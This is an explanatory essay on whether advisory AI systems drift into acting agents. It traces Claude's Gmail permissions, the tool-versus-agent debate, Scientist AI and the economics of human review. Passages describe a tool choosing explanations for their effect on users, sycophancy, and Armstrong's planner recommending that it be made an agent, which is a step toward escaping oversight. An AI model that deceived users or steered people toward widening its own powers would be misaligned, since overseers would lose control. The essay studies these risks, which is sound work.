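# Do advisory-only AI systems stay advisory?

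## What "advisory-only" means, and the steps from advice to action

An advisory-only AI system gives people information or recommendations and leaves every resulting action to a person. Examples include software that marks suspicious areas on a scan for a radiologist, a route planner, and a chatbot that suggests how to answer a letter. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called software that only reports its conclusion "tool AI". An agent, by contrast, works out what to do and then does it.

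Organisations often choose advisory systems so that a person can catch a wrong output before it has consequences. But having a person review outputs takes time and costs money, and in many jobs the software could act at once. The question is whether systems that start out advisory stay that way under this pressure.

### One email assistant, six steps

Suppose a shop owner connects an AI assistant to her mailbox. A supplier writes to ask whether he can move Tuesday's delivery to Thursday, when the shop is closed. The assistant can help with the reply in six ways, each leaving the owner less to do than the one before.

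1. It reads and summarises. The owner sees a line about the request, decides what to do and writes the reply herself. If the summary gives the wrong day, the error stays on her screen until she acts on it, and she can open the original to check. If the summary leaves the message out altogether, nothing prompts her to look.
2. It recommends. Next to the summary stands a suggestion to accept. She still decides and still writes, so the bad advice does harm only if she takes it.
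3. It drafts. An acceptance waits in her drafts folder, and she decides and executes in one movement by pressing send. The mistake now comes ready-made, and a hurried glance is enough to let it out.
4. It acts after approval. A box shows the proposed reply, she clicks yes, and the software sends it. She has decided but the software has executed. The supplier receives the mistake if she clicks without reading.
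5. It acts unless vetoed. The assistant announces that the acceptance will go out at three o'clock unless she stops it. Here the software decides and executes, subject to her right to cancel, which is worth little on an afternoon when she is serving customers.
6. It acts and reports later. She learns of the acceptance from an evening summary. Deciding and executing have both passed to the software, and all she can do about a mistake is repair it, with a second email if the supplier has not yet loaded the van.

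Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, has moved most of the way from advice to action in users' real mailboxes. It began at step one in April 2025, when Anthropic's *Claude takes research to new places* announced that Claude could search a user's Gmail and report back with citations to the messages. In August 2026, Claude became able to send emails. It needed approval by default, but users could switch this requirement off, as Schoon reported in *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*. TechRadar described many worried replies to the announcement. Then, on October 22, 2026, Anthropic said that "auto mode" would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on several of its plans. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude can send emails in this mode without asking the user, unless an automated check flags them as risky or the user's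 organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions.

The move from reading to something close to step six took about eighteen months. It falls short of step six because the user still has to ask for a reply before Claude sends one. A veto like the one in step five also remains, but a program applies it.

### What has to change for advice to become action

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that responds to text with more text. A tool call is a part of that output, in a fixed format, that names a function and its inputs so that the surrounding software can run it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025) dates MCP's release to November 2024. A permission is a rule, in the surrounding software or in the service being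 called, that determines which calls run and whether a person must approve them first.

The model therefore never accesses the mailbox directly. Anthropic's *Gmail* directory entry lists the functions that Claude can call. Some of them, such as `search_threads` and `get_thread`, look at messages, while others, such as `create_draft`, `reply` and `send_message`, change something. In the model's output, a search and a sent email have the same form: a function name followed by inputs. Read-only access is permission to look at data or systems but not to change them. Write access is permission to change something outside the model, such as a file, a record, a payment or a machine setting. An adviser can become an agent without a new model if somebody adds an entry to the list of functions. Even drafting requires some write access, since saving a draft changes the mailbox, although only its owner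 can see the difference.

Labels are a poor guide to whether a system can only read data or can also act on it. Under MCP, a developer can mark a tool as read-only, and an app may then skip the confirmation box. Model Context Protocol (2026) calls these marks hints and points out that a dishonest supplier can mark a tool read-only even if it deletes the user's files. Documentation can also mislead by accident. One Anthropic setup guide describes the Gmail connection as read-only and unable to create, send or modify messages, while the company's support page lists sending among its functions. The guide is probably out of date, but a user who relied on it would think the system could only advise her.

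### Four parts, and two ways to stop being advisory

Every system on this path involves four tasks: gathering data, computing a recommendation, approving it and executing it. In an advisory-only system, the software does the first two and a person does the last two. The software takes over execution at step four, and approval as well at steps five and six.

Engineers have ranked automation this way for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea vehicles remotely to the levels of driving automation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks AI agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and, at the top, an observer who can only watch or pull an emergency switch. The paper also separates an agent's autonomy,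 meaning how far its designers let it run without the user, from the reach that its tools give it. That distinction matters more here than the ranking. An agent with a browser and a bank login has more reach than one with only a calculator, even if the first must ask before every move and the second works all day unwatched.

Because reach and supervision vary independently, a system can stop being advisory through either of them.

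A company can visibly turn an advisory system into one that acts by giving it write access. Sometimes the company does this in one announced release. Often it adds permissions one at a time, each reasonable alone: to label messages, then to save drafts, then to send to colleagues, then to send to anyone. This gradual widening of what a system is technically allowed to do is called permission creep. It leaves traces in settings and release notes, so an investigator can usually date it.

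The other way requires no change in permissions. People stop checking the advice, and the system's output then determines the outcome, even if a person still takes the final action. When the system asks for consent and people approve its proposals without checking them, this is called rubber-stamping. People can also stop checking a system that never asks for consent. In *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026) describes letting several assistants sort his inbox. He rejects every reply they draft, because he wants to know what goes out in his name. At first he also kept checking the inbox himself, but a few months later he was working from a checklist of the messages the assistants had picked out as needing an answer. If they pass over a message, its sender gets no reply, even though no software has sent, deleted or changed anything. Siegler is one technology columnist who likes new products,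 and he seems content with the arrangement. His case shows only that the change can happen at step one, where a system that just reads email would look harmless to anyone checking its permissions.

Rubber-stamping can also lead to a change in permissions. Once a reviewer approves everything, the approval step seems only to add delay, so the vendor has a reason to remove it. Anthropic argued partly along these lines in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which says approval can become a habit.

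A staged handover differs from both kinds of drift because the move from advice to control is planned, with tests and criteria stated in advance. Feng and colleagues propose a strict version, in which an outside body would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may run. The certificate would be valid only for a given set of tools and a given setting. If the developer added, say, a tool that can alter a database, the certificate would lapse and the developer would have to apply again.

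Auto mode falls between a staged handover and drift. Before changing the default in Claude Code, its programming assistant, Anthropic spent months comparing the automated check with human reviewers and brought in outside testers to attack it. That is far more than drift involves. But Anthropic ran the tests and made the decision itself, and it didn't mention in its announcement any pass mark set beforehand. Its published figures also cover only Claude Code, although the October change reached most of its other apps. The label "staged handover" is fair for programming, with reservations, but there is less public evidence for it in email.

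### Three hard cases

A navigation app has no write access, because it cannot turn the wheel. If everyone follows its route, the only doubt is whether drivers still check it. A driver who sees water across the road will not follow the route into it, but the same driver cannot tell that another route was four minutes shorter, and so follows the app blindly on that point. The app therefore remains an adviser about visible hazards but has more or less taken over the choice between two clear roads. Near-universal compliance does not prove much, since people also follow good advice after checking it. A reviewer who agrees with 99 proposals in 100 may not be checking them, or may have stopped the only bad one. A better test is the catch rate, the share of bad proposals that a reviewer stops.

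A credit score that a bank always follows is easier to judge. The scoring company has no access to the bank's loan system, and a bank employee may sign every letter. But every wrong score becomes a wrong refusal, so the catch rate is zero and the score is no longer advice. The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar view of the German agency SCHUFA in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), although SCHUFA had maintained that its clients made the actual decisions. A lender that receives only a number also has little to check it against, unlike the driver, who can look through the windscreen.

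A coding assistant that edits files only after a person clicks to approve is an agent with an approval step, not an advisory-only system, because the software makes the edit. This is true even if the programmer reads every change before agreeing and so keeps full control over the decision. In March 2026 Claude Code asked by default for approval before each file write and each shell command (an instruction typed directly to the computer), according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*.

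The distinction matters when the person is absent, even though pressing "send" on a draft takes the same effort as pressing "approve" on a proposal. Software that can only propose an edit has no effect if nobody is there to act on it, but software that already has write access can carry on alone after a single change of setting. Users have a standing reason to make that change, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes: with frequent approvals, a user cannot start a large task and walk away.

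*From Recommender to Actor* (Rashid, 2026) draws the line differently, using four criteria for when an output counts as an act: causal efficacy, autonomy, irreversibility and moral salience. Rashid's essay *When the Machine Starts to Act* puts them as questions about whether the system can change something outside itself, whether it chooses the means, whether the result is hard to undo, and whether the result matters for people or institutions. By these criteria, an unapproved edit that one keystroke reverses hardly counts, while a bank transfer counts heavily. The criteria are good for judging how much a loss of control matters but less suited to detecting one, because people can argue at length about moral salience, whereas they can usually check a log to see which program sent an email.

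### What would count as an answer

Claude's progress through the mailbox is a single case, and an easy one to pick because the assistant moved from advice to action. To answer the question, we need to know how many of the systems deployed as advisers later gained write access or lost their human check, how quickly this happened, and how many did neither. Counts of agents in general don't provide this. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) sorted 177,436 publicly available MCP tools into those that perceive, those that reason and those that act, and found that action tools rose from 27% of total use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. But many of those tools may have gone to agents that were never advisers, and the measure of use is based on downloads, which don't show whether anyone ran the tool.

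An answer also needs to explain why advisory systems change, because different causes call for different remedies. If they change because acting directly is cheaper, a rule that forbids write access may keep them advisory, but it won't stop a loan officer from always agreeing with the score. If they change because models improve, human reviewers may find fewer errors each year, which would leave less reason to keep the review.

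Whether a system has moved from advice to action is a separate question from whether the change does harm. A reviewer who approves everything catches no mistakes, so replacing them with an automated check could reduce errors. In other cases, the reviewer may be the only one who knows a relevant fact, such as that a shop is closed on Thursdays, and removing them could lead to more errors.

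## The argument over tool AI and agent AI

Researchers were arguing about whether AI would stay advisory years before anyone could connect a language model to an email account. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky published a critique of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a non-profit that studied how to make very capable AI safe. One of his objections, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute assumed such an AI would be an agent. Karnofsky thought people would by default build a different, safer kind of AI.

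### Report or execute

Karnofsky's example of a tool AI was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes on things like distance and traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings and look at another. Karnofsky argued that the program has no reason to trick her, because its instructions end with showing her the result.

Karnofsky described both tools and agents as working in two steps. The software first calculates which action would best achieve some goal, such as a short journey, given the data it has. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, whereas an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky believed that programmers could separate these steps in nearly all existing software, and so could make it work as either a tool or an agent. For example, IBM's quiz program Watson spoke its answers when it played on *Jeopardy!*, but it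 could just as easily have listed its candidate answers with a score for each.

A year earlier, in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, Karnofsky had sketched the design as pseudocode. Simplified, it runs:

```
goal = interpret(request)
for each action in possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score = rate(outcome, goal)
    keep the action if its score is the best so far
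report(best_action)
```

Changing `report` to `execute` in the last line makes the tool an agent.

Tallinn asked about a similar change, whether it would be trivial to wrap the tool in a main loop that used its predictions to pursue a goal. A reader paraphrased Karnofsky's answer as "probably though not definitely". Karnofsky doubted that a loop able only to send data over a network could do as much as a healthy person with plenty of money.

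The concession matters because the execution step is separate, so a programmer can add it even if an earlier one left it out. Karnofsky had shown that builders have a choice. He expected them to choose tools because practically all software could run as a tool and usually did. He considered that developers racing for power might build agents anyway, but answered that they would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety and that the remedy was security measures to stop them.

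Karnofsky also expected some tools to gain autonomy. Critics had told him that a tool would have to act in order to collect data. He replied that it could recommend what to collect, and that its makers could let it skip particular steps of human review once those steps had been shown to work. His defence of tools therefore included something close to a staged handover.

### Yudkowsky on explanations and on software that never asks

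Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He allowed that a tool might be the best design, but disputed that it would be easy to make safe and that software naturally tends towards that design.

His safety argument concerns the `report` line, which looks harmless. If a user asks the chess computer Deep Blue why she should move a pawn, the true answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein will fold as predicted. To fix this, designers could require plans that the user can understand, but the program would then have to model the user and predict how each possible explanation would change her beliefs. Giving an explanation would become an action that the program chooses for its effect on her.

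If the program scores explanations only by how good the final outcome is, a false statement that leads the user to a good outcome scores well. Scoring them by accuracy doesn't solve the problem. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers, accurately, that he will die soon whatever he does. The patient then kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no treatment cost.

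The argument has little force against Google Maps, which draws every route by the same fixed rules, but it has more against chatbots, which developers commonly train on human ratings. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method rewards answers for their effect on the person judging them. It gives sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as a present-day result. A chatbot can have this fault even if it has no write access.

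Yudkowsky's economic argument is that most software acts without asking for human input, because human advice usually isn't worth the time and effort of asking for it. A computer reallocates its memory without a confirmation box, a car adjusts its fuel mix without consulting the driver, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People overestimate how much software asks for their input because they notice the small part that does. The exceptions are mainly tasks where people can still do something the program can't, such as suggesting a route to a proof.

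This is a good answer to Karnofsky's claim about software in general. It is weaker evidence about advisory systems that later gain control, because the program that sets a car's fuel mix did not start out by recommending one. Yudkowsky also wrote that he had thought about what is gained when a human approves a machine's suggestion, but had not got far in stating it precisely.

### Gwern's two reasons to expect agents

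In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen draws on these points to argue that agents will beat tools commercially and will also be more intelligent.

The commercial argument is that customers want results, and advice is only a means to them. A traveller, for example, wants directions only in order to arrive. A person has to spend time turning advice into a result, and that time makes up more of the total delay as the software gets faster. The person's corrections also become less useful as the software improves, and eventually do more harm than good. Firms and armies that keep a person in the process then lose to rivals that don't. Gwern concludes that buyers will prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse, though he grants that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the change.

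His evidence about corrections comes from advanced chess, in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players below grandmaster level let programs do most of the playing and won by choosing well among the moves that several programs suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. The human partner now mostly prepares openings before the game.

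Chess is an unusually favorable example for the argument. Everything relevant is on the board, so the human partner has no information that the program lacks, and a mistake only loses a game. By contrast, a shop owner whose email assistant doesn't have her opening hours can correct what it writes about them, and her corrections stay valuable at least until someone gives it that information.

The argument about intelligence is that a system learns better when it can choose its actions. Suppose a label switches from "no" to "yes" somewhere on a line from 0 to 1, and a program has to find the switching point to within an error of ε. With randomly drawn examples, it needs roughly 1/ε of them, or about 1,000 for an error of one-thousandth. If it can choose which points to test, it can test the midpoint, discard the half that can't contain the switch, and repeat. That takes about log₂(1/ε) examples,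 or about 10 for the same error.

Gwern applies the same reasoning to which parts of an input a network examines, how long it computes, which data it trains on and how engineers design it. He adds that some skills are almost impossible to learn from passive data. A record of random robot-arm movements, for example, may not contain a single successful grip for a program to learn from. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reached professional strength by predicting moves in human games, but became superhuman only by playing against itself.

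But most of these "actions" happen inside the computer. A network that chooses which part of a scan to examine can still report its finding to a radiologist, and a person could place all of AlphaGo's stones. The argument gives developers a reason to train systems by trial and error, but it gives a hospital a reason to grant write access only where a system must experiment on the real world to learn. It affects deployment indirectly, because once a developer has trained a system to act well in simulation, letting it act for customers takes less extra work.

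### The proof that agents include tools

Gwern also offers a proof, which he calls trivial, that an agent can always match a tool. An agent can decline to do anything except communicate, so every strategy open to a tool is open to an agent as well. If T is the set of strategies available to the tool, A the larger set available to the agent, and V(s) the value of a strategy s, then

max V(s) over A ≥ max V(s) over T

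because adding options can't lower a maximum.

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool. Gwern says a real agent benefits only if it has enough data to learn where it should stop acting, and a long enough future for the gains from exploration to outweigh the losses. An ordinary deployment may not meet these conditions. For example, a business can't let its software send a few hundred mistaken payments to learn which ones it shouldn't send.

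In practice, owners get an agent with an imperfect strategy, and extra options can then leave them worse off. Suppose an agent answers 1,000 emails and saves its owner the minute she would have spent checking each one. It gets ten wrong, and each mistake takes two hours to fix, so she loses 1,200 minutes to save 1,000. A tool with the same judgement would have made the same ten mistakes in drafts. She would be better off with the tool if she caught at least nine of them, and with the agent if she caught eight or fewer. The proof shows that a better agent is possible, one that would have left those ten emails alone, but not how to find it.

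It also assumes that V measures what the owner wants. If V is only a stand-in, a larger set of options contains more ways to raise V at her expense. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues warn in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that a capable agent could turn a small ambiguity in its instructions into serious harm. Employers deal with a milder form of the problem by limiting what staff can do. Banks, for example, don't give every clerk a key to the vault, even though a key only adds to what a clerk can do.

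### A planner that recommends making itself an agent

In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who works on AI safety, imagines someone asking a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources she controls, which include the AI itself. He argues that if the AI is very capable, the best plan for almost any goal is to turn it into an agent with that goal. A complicated plan might do this without mentioning it, or might have a similar effect by getting people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice.

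Despite the title, the argument works even if the software doesn't want anything, as long as it searches through possible plans that include some in which it acts. One commenter objected that a tool told to complete a limited task and stop would not set up an agent that carries on. Armstrong replied that a tool can suggest a plan and then stop, but the plan can still be to turn the tool into an agent. He accepted that he could show this only for a toy case and that it was an open question how far it extends to real systems.

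In an everyday version, a manager asks a coding assistant how her team could release software faster, and it recommends letting it merge its own changes. That may be good advice, and it changes nothing unless she accepts it, but it comes from the system that would receive the extra permissions. Another commenter under Armstrong's post worried more about the people, and asked how to stop them from making a tool more of an agent when each small step seems like a good idea at the time. This permission creep doesn't require a planner as capable as Armstrong's.

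### The case that tools will keep a place

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, replied to Gwern that tools and agents specialise more than they compete. He accepted that agents are useful and that people will build them, and he did not argue for keeping a human in every loop. He argued that most of the intelligence comes from training very large models to predict fixed data. He estimated that 99.9% of the computation in GPT-3.5 went into predicting the next piece of text. A light "adapter" then turned that predictor into a chatbot.

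This weakens Gwern's argument about intelligence, since it suggests that passive prediction can make a system very capable. But it doesn't make advisory systems any more likely to stay advisory. If the predictor takes most of the computation and the adapter takes little, a company that owns a good adviser can turn it into an agent with little extra computation, much as Tallinn suspected. Barak's figure also describes a model from 2022, so it can't show how developers divide their computation today.

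Eric Drexler questioned whether advanced AI would be a single agent at all. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a growing collection of AI services that each perform some kind of task. In this model, agents are "a class of service-providing products" (quoted in *Comprehensive AI Services*), and progress in AI doesn't depend on them. The newsletter Import AI (2026) credits Drexler with foreseeing that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services. Drexler wrote in 2023 that his abstract model fitted events quite well, although language models had developed in ways he had not anticipated.

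If agency is an optional product, what matters is whether customers buy it. A critic of the services model pointed out one reason they would. Services can do all the productive work in an economy, but someone who simply wants more money has a use for an agent that can earn it with little supervision.

### Scientist AI

The proposal that goes furthest towards a powerful system that only predicts is "Scientist AI", which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues put forward in 2025. It would build theories to explain data and answer questions with probabilities. They foresaw it helping human scientists, checking the actions that AI agents propose, and helping researchers build more capable AI safely. They also argued that probabilistic predictions can be used to design experiments, so scientific discovery would not need agents trained by trial and error. This directly answers Gwern's argument. A system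 can work out which experiment would be most informative and leave a person to run it, although the person still needs time to do so.

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build the system. Its central part, the Predictor, receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that the training data would present verified measurements as facts, but most text only as a record of what someone said. The Predictor then has to explain why people wrote what they wrote, which is meant to keep it from imitating their goals. Training also never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone reads it. This addresses Yudkowsky's worry about explanations selected for their effect on the user.

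A separate program, the scaffold, decides whether to release each answer. It asks the Predictor how likely some specified harm H is if the answer goes out and if it doesn't, and releases the answer only if

logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold) < α

where logit p is ln(p/(1 − p)) and α is a threshold set by the designers. If release would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, the left-hand side is about 0.7. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts their chance of success at 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the scaffold withholds it.

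The latest result is theoretical. In July 2026 Bengio and colleagues proved a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that adds more than an accepted amount of risk even with the scaffold's check in place:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

They group untrained Predictors by how well each fits the training objective and define R as the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot would have to get 100 critical judgements wrong for each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and all were independent, the probability of making them all would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

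Those numbers are illustrative, and real errors tend to have common causes. Nobody can yet calculate C or R in practice, and the authors have not shown that R is small for any specific scenario. The forum post *Some thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues that a successful Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as agents. LawZero's list of publications in late November 2026 included no results from a trained Scientist AI. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

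Even if the theory holds, it covers only goals that arise inside the Predictor. People could still build an agent around one, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. *AI Safety* (2026) describes such an arrangement, in which the scaffold receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions such as installing a software patch. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the organisation is now researching extensions of this kind. LawZero's first intended product would monitor agents such as Claude and block actions that it rates as too risky. A system that blocks actions automatically has taken over the approval step, so it is no longer strictly advisory, although it can only veto actions.

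### How the predictions have fared

In 2023, *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* put that question to readers of the forum LessWrong. One reader credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing the boom in generative AI but thought Gwern was winning, because companies were already turning the new models into agents as fast as they could. On another forum, someone judged both sides "fairly wrong" because models were far more general than the tool camp had expected, yet surprisingly "extremely non-agentic". A third commentator disagreed, but promised to admit to having been very wrong if, in five years, the most general systems still couldn't take long series of actions without a person and nobody had agreed to hold them back.

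"Non-agentic" was a fair description of chatbots in 2023, but it doesn't describe the leading systems now. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) reports that in March 2026 *Nature* published research on The AI Scientist, a system that carries out a research project from the first idea to the finished paper. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes an autonomous research agent from Google Cloud that improved on the best human results in 86 of 107 research problems. In Foundation for American Innovation's *Among the Agents* (2026), the writer lists smaller jobs he had automated in the previous month, including his invoices and the collection of every state bill about AI.

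Gwern's commercial prediction has held up best. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, was written to accompany a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It attributes the shift to ordinary business reasons: users want agents, and investors are excited about them. Yudkowsky and Soares have long warned about agents, so they are not neutral observers, but the companies' own announcements match this explanation. Claude's move from reading email to sending it also fits.

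Gwern's record on intelligence is mixed. The models that made general-purpose agents practical learned most of what they knew by predicting text, as Barak said. Gwern later remarked on how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after training only on prediction. This counted against his claim that tools would be less intelligent than agents, but it supported his view that they would be hard to keep as tools.

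Karnofsky was right that an AI can work out an action without carrying it out, as Claude's adjustable email permissions show. He expected tools to be the default, which fit the chatbots of 2023 well but no longer fits what the leading companies are building. Much of what people use AI for may still be advice, but none of this evidence measures how much.

The spread of agents doesn't show whether he was right that tools are safer. A company may switch to an agent because it is cheaper, even if it causes more harm, particularly when the harm falls on people outside the company.

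## What it costs to keep a person in the decision

Gwern expected agents to win customers because people take time to turn advice into results. The size of the agents' advantage depends on how much time a person adds and how many mistakes the person prevents.

### The arithmetic of speed

Suppose an AI system takes one minute to draft a reply to a customer, and an employee takes four minutes to check and send it. Making the AI infinitely fast would cut the time per reply from five minutes to four, which would raise output to only 1.25 times its current level. Dropping the employee's check instead would cut the time to one minute and raise output to five times its current level.

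This is an instance of Amdahl's law, which comes from parallel computing. If a share a of a job runs N times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − a) + a/N)

However large N becomes, the factor can't exceed 1/(1 − a). Here a is one minute in five, or 0.2, so the limit is 1.25. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the formula to AI agents, with human judgement as the part that extra agents can't speed up.

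The example assumes that the AI waits while the employee checks each reply. If it drafts the next one during the check, the employee checks 15 replies an hour and a faster AI only lengthens the queue. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) describes the same problem in chip design, where an agent can produce more variants than engineers and testing tools can inspect. The number of accepted changes then falls even as the number of proposals rises. A company can hire more reviewers, but it needs four for every 60 replies an hour.

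It could also check only some of the replies. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, gives a formula for the smallest share that will do. If the AI gets a share s right, the company needs a share t to be right, and reviewers catch a share q of the errors they look at, they must review at least

(t − s) / ((1 − s) × q)

of the output. In Azevedo's example the AI is right 55% of the time, the target is 80% and reviewers catch 65% of errors, so they must look at 85% of everything. If the AI improved to 75%, the same formula would give 31%, and at 80% it would give zero. A company with a fixed quality target therefore has less and less reason to review as its AI improves, even though reviewers would still find errors.

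The fivefold gain from dropping review includes wrong replies. Suppose 5% of the drafts are wrong and each wrong reply takes an employee two hours to fix. Sixty unchecked replies then contain three errors, which take six hours to fix. Checking all 60 takes four hours and, if reviewers catch 60% of the errors, cuts repairs to 2.4 hours. Dropping the check therefore saves 24 minutes of labour out of 6.4 hours. Customers hear back sooner, but most of the time saved on checking is spent on repairs. For this reason, Wang proposes that chip designers measure the time to an accepted change instead of the time to a first draft, which leaves out most of the work.

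### When checking pays

The same comparison works in money. Let c be the cost of reviewing one action, including the cost of delay, p the probability that the action is wrong, q the catch rate and L the loss from an error that nobody catches. Review saves L only when there is an error and the reviewer catches it, so it pays as long as

p × q × L > c

Four minutes of an employee's time at $30 an hour costs $2. The table shows what review is worth per action in four situations.

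| Situation | p | q | L to the company | Value of review | Worth $2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 0.6 | $100 | $3.00 | Yes |
| The AI improves | 2% | 0.6 | $100 | $1.20 | No |
| Reviewers pay less attention | 5% | 0.3 | $100 | $1.50 | No |
| Others bear 70% of the loss | 5% | 0.6 | $30 | $0.90 | No |

With a catch rate of 0.6 and a loss of $100, the company should stop reviewing once the error rate falls below 3.3%. That would be sensible for everyone, because the reviews would cost more than the errors they prevent.

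Review saves less when reviewers catch a smaller share of errors, just as it does when the AI makes fewer errors. At an error rate of 5%, review costs more than it saves once reviewers catch fewer than 40% of errors. But in that case the AI has not improved, and the company could try to make the reviewers more effective instead of dropping review.

The last row shows a conflict of interest. A company that bears only 30% of the loss gains $1.10 per action by dropping review, because it saves $2 and takes on another $0.90 in expected losses. Other people bear the remaining $2.10 in expected losses, so society as a whole is $1 worse off per action, even though the company has calculated its own gain correctly.

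The rule leaves out good proposals that reviewers wrongly reject. If a good action is worth $20 and reviewers reject 5% of good actions by mistake, they lose about $0.95 per action, nearly all of the $1 margin at the starting point. Human mistakes had a similar effect in Gwern's chess example.

Tasks also differ in how c compares with L. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) note in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the first AI products to spread widely were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. A long task costs more to check, but an error in it may also cause a larger loss. The paper's model assumes that automating work keeps getting cheaper while human time limits how cheap checking can get. If this is right, more tasks will become cheap for AI to do but too expensive for people to check.

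### Errors that the record hides

A company rarely knows p, the share of the AI's work that is right before review. It may estimate p from finished work, which reviewers have already corrected, a mistake Azevedo calls "masking". In one of his examples, an AI system is right 67% of the time and reviewers catch 70% of its errors, so 90% of the finished work is right. If a manager credits the AI with that 90% and removes the reviewers, only 67% of the finished work will be right. A company can avoid this mistake by recording how often the AI is right before anyone corrects it.

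Rare disasters are harder to measure. Suppose one action in 100,000 causes a loss of $1 million. The average loss is $10 per action, so a reviewer who caught 60% of these disasters would save $6 for each $2 spent. But a record of 10,000 actions has about a 90% chance of containing no disaster at all:

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.905

In 10,000 reviews, the company would probably prevent nothing serious. Review is not worthwhile in this case if fewer than one in 300,000 actions leads to disaster. To be 95% confident that disasters are that rare, the company would need to see about 900,000 actions without one.

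Suppose ten companies drop review after a clean record and each run another 10,000 actions. On average, they will suffer one disaster between them. Most of the ten will have lower costs and no accident, and look like examples to follow.

### Formal and real authority

Economists studied the choice between taking advice and handing over a decision long before AI made it pressing. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over what happens). Company boards often have formal authority but little real authority.

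In their model, a boss and a subordinate consider several possible projects, some of them harmful. Each can work to find out what the projects are worth, but may fail. If the boss succeeds, she picks the project that is best for her. If she fails, she accepts whatever the subordinate suggests, because a project she chose herself could be worse. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the boss keeps the right to overrule him.

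In this model, rubber-stamping is the best choice for a supervisor who hasn't had time to look into the matter. She does it more often when she has many subordinates to oversee or when the decision is urgent. If delay is harmful and she mostly trusts the subordinate, she approves without checking at all.

The model also gives a value for the right to overrule. Let E be the probability that the boss is informed, e the probability that the subordinate is, B the profit from her preferred project, and α the probability that both prefer the same one. In the simplest version, the project she doesn't prefer earns her nothing. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she can expect

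E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B if she keeps the decision, and

e·α·B + (1 − e)·E·B if she delegates it.

If both people's efforts are held fixed, the right to overrule is worth E × e × (1 − α) × B. The right has value only when both are informed and they disagree, so the formula multiplies the superior's chance of being informed (E), the subordinate's (e), the chance that they disagree (1 − α) and what she gains by overruling (B). If she is informed 30% of the time, the subordinate is informed 90% of the time, they disagree in 5% of cases and B is $100, the right is worth $1.35 per decision. The formula has the same form as the review rule, with her chance of being informed replacing the catch rate.

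Aghion and Tirole's main argument for delegation is that a subordinate works harder to find good projects when nobody can overrule him. They also show that it can be best to give a boss more subordinates than she can properly supervise, because she then interferes less. This argument mostly doesn't apply to software, since rejecting its drafts doesn't reduce its effort, but reviewing its work still takes the boss's time.

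They also describe an arrangement between approval and full delegation. The subordinate starts without asking, and the boss can stop him later. Stopping him has a downside, so she does it only when the project is bad enough to justify it. An email assistant that sends messages unless the user vetoes them works this way. The arrangement suits actions that are easy to reverse, and sending an email usually isn't one.

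### Why an adviser's bias can favour delegation

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, concludes that a person should often let a better-informed adviser decide, even if the adviser wants something slightly different, because a biased adviser's advice leaves out some of what the adviser knows. She should keep the decision only if the conflict between them is large compared with her own uncertainty.

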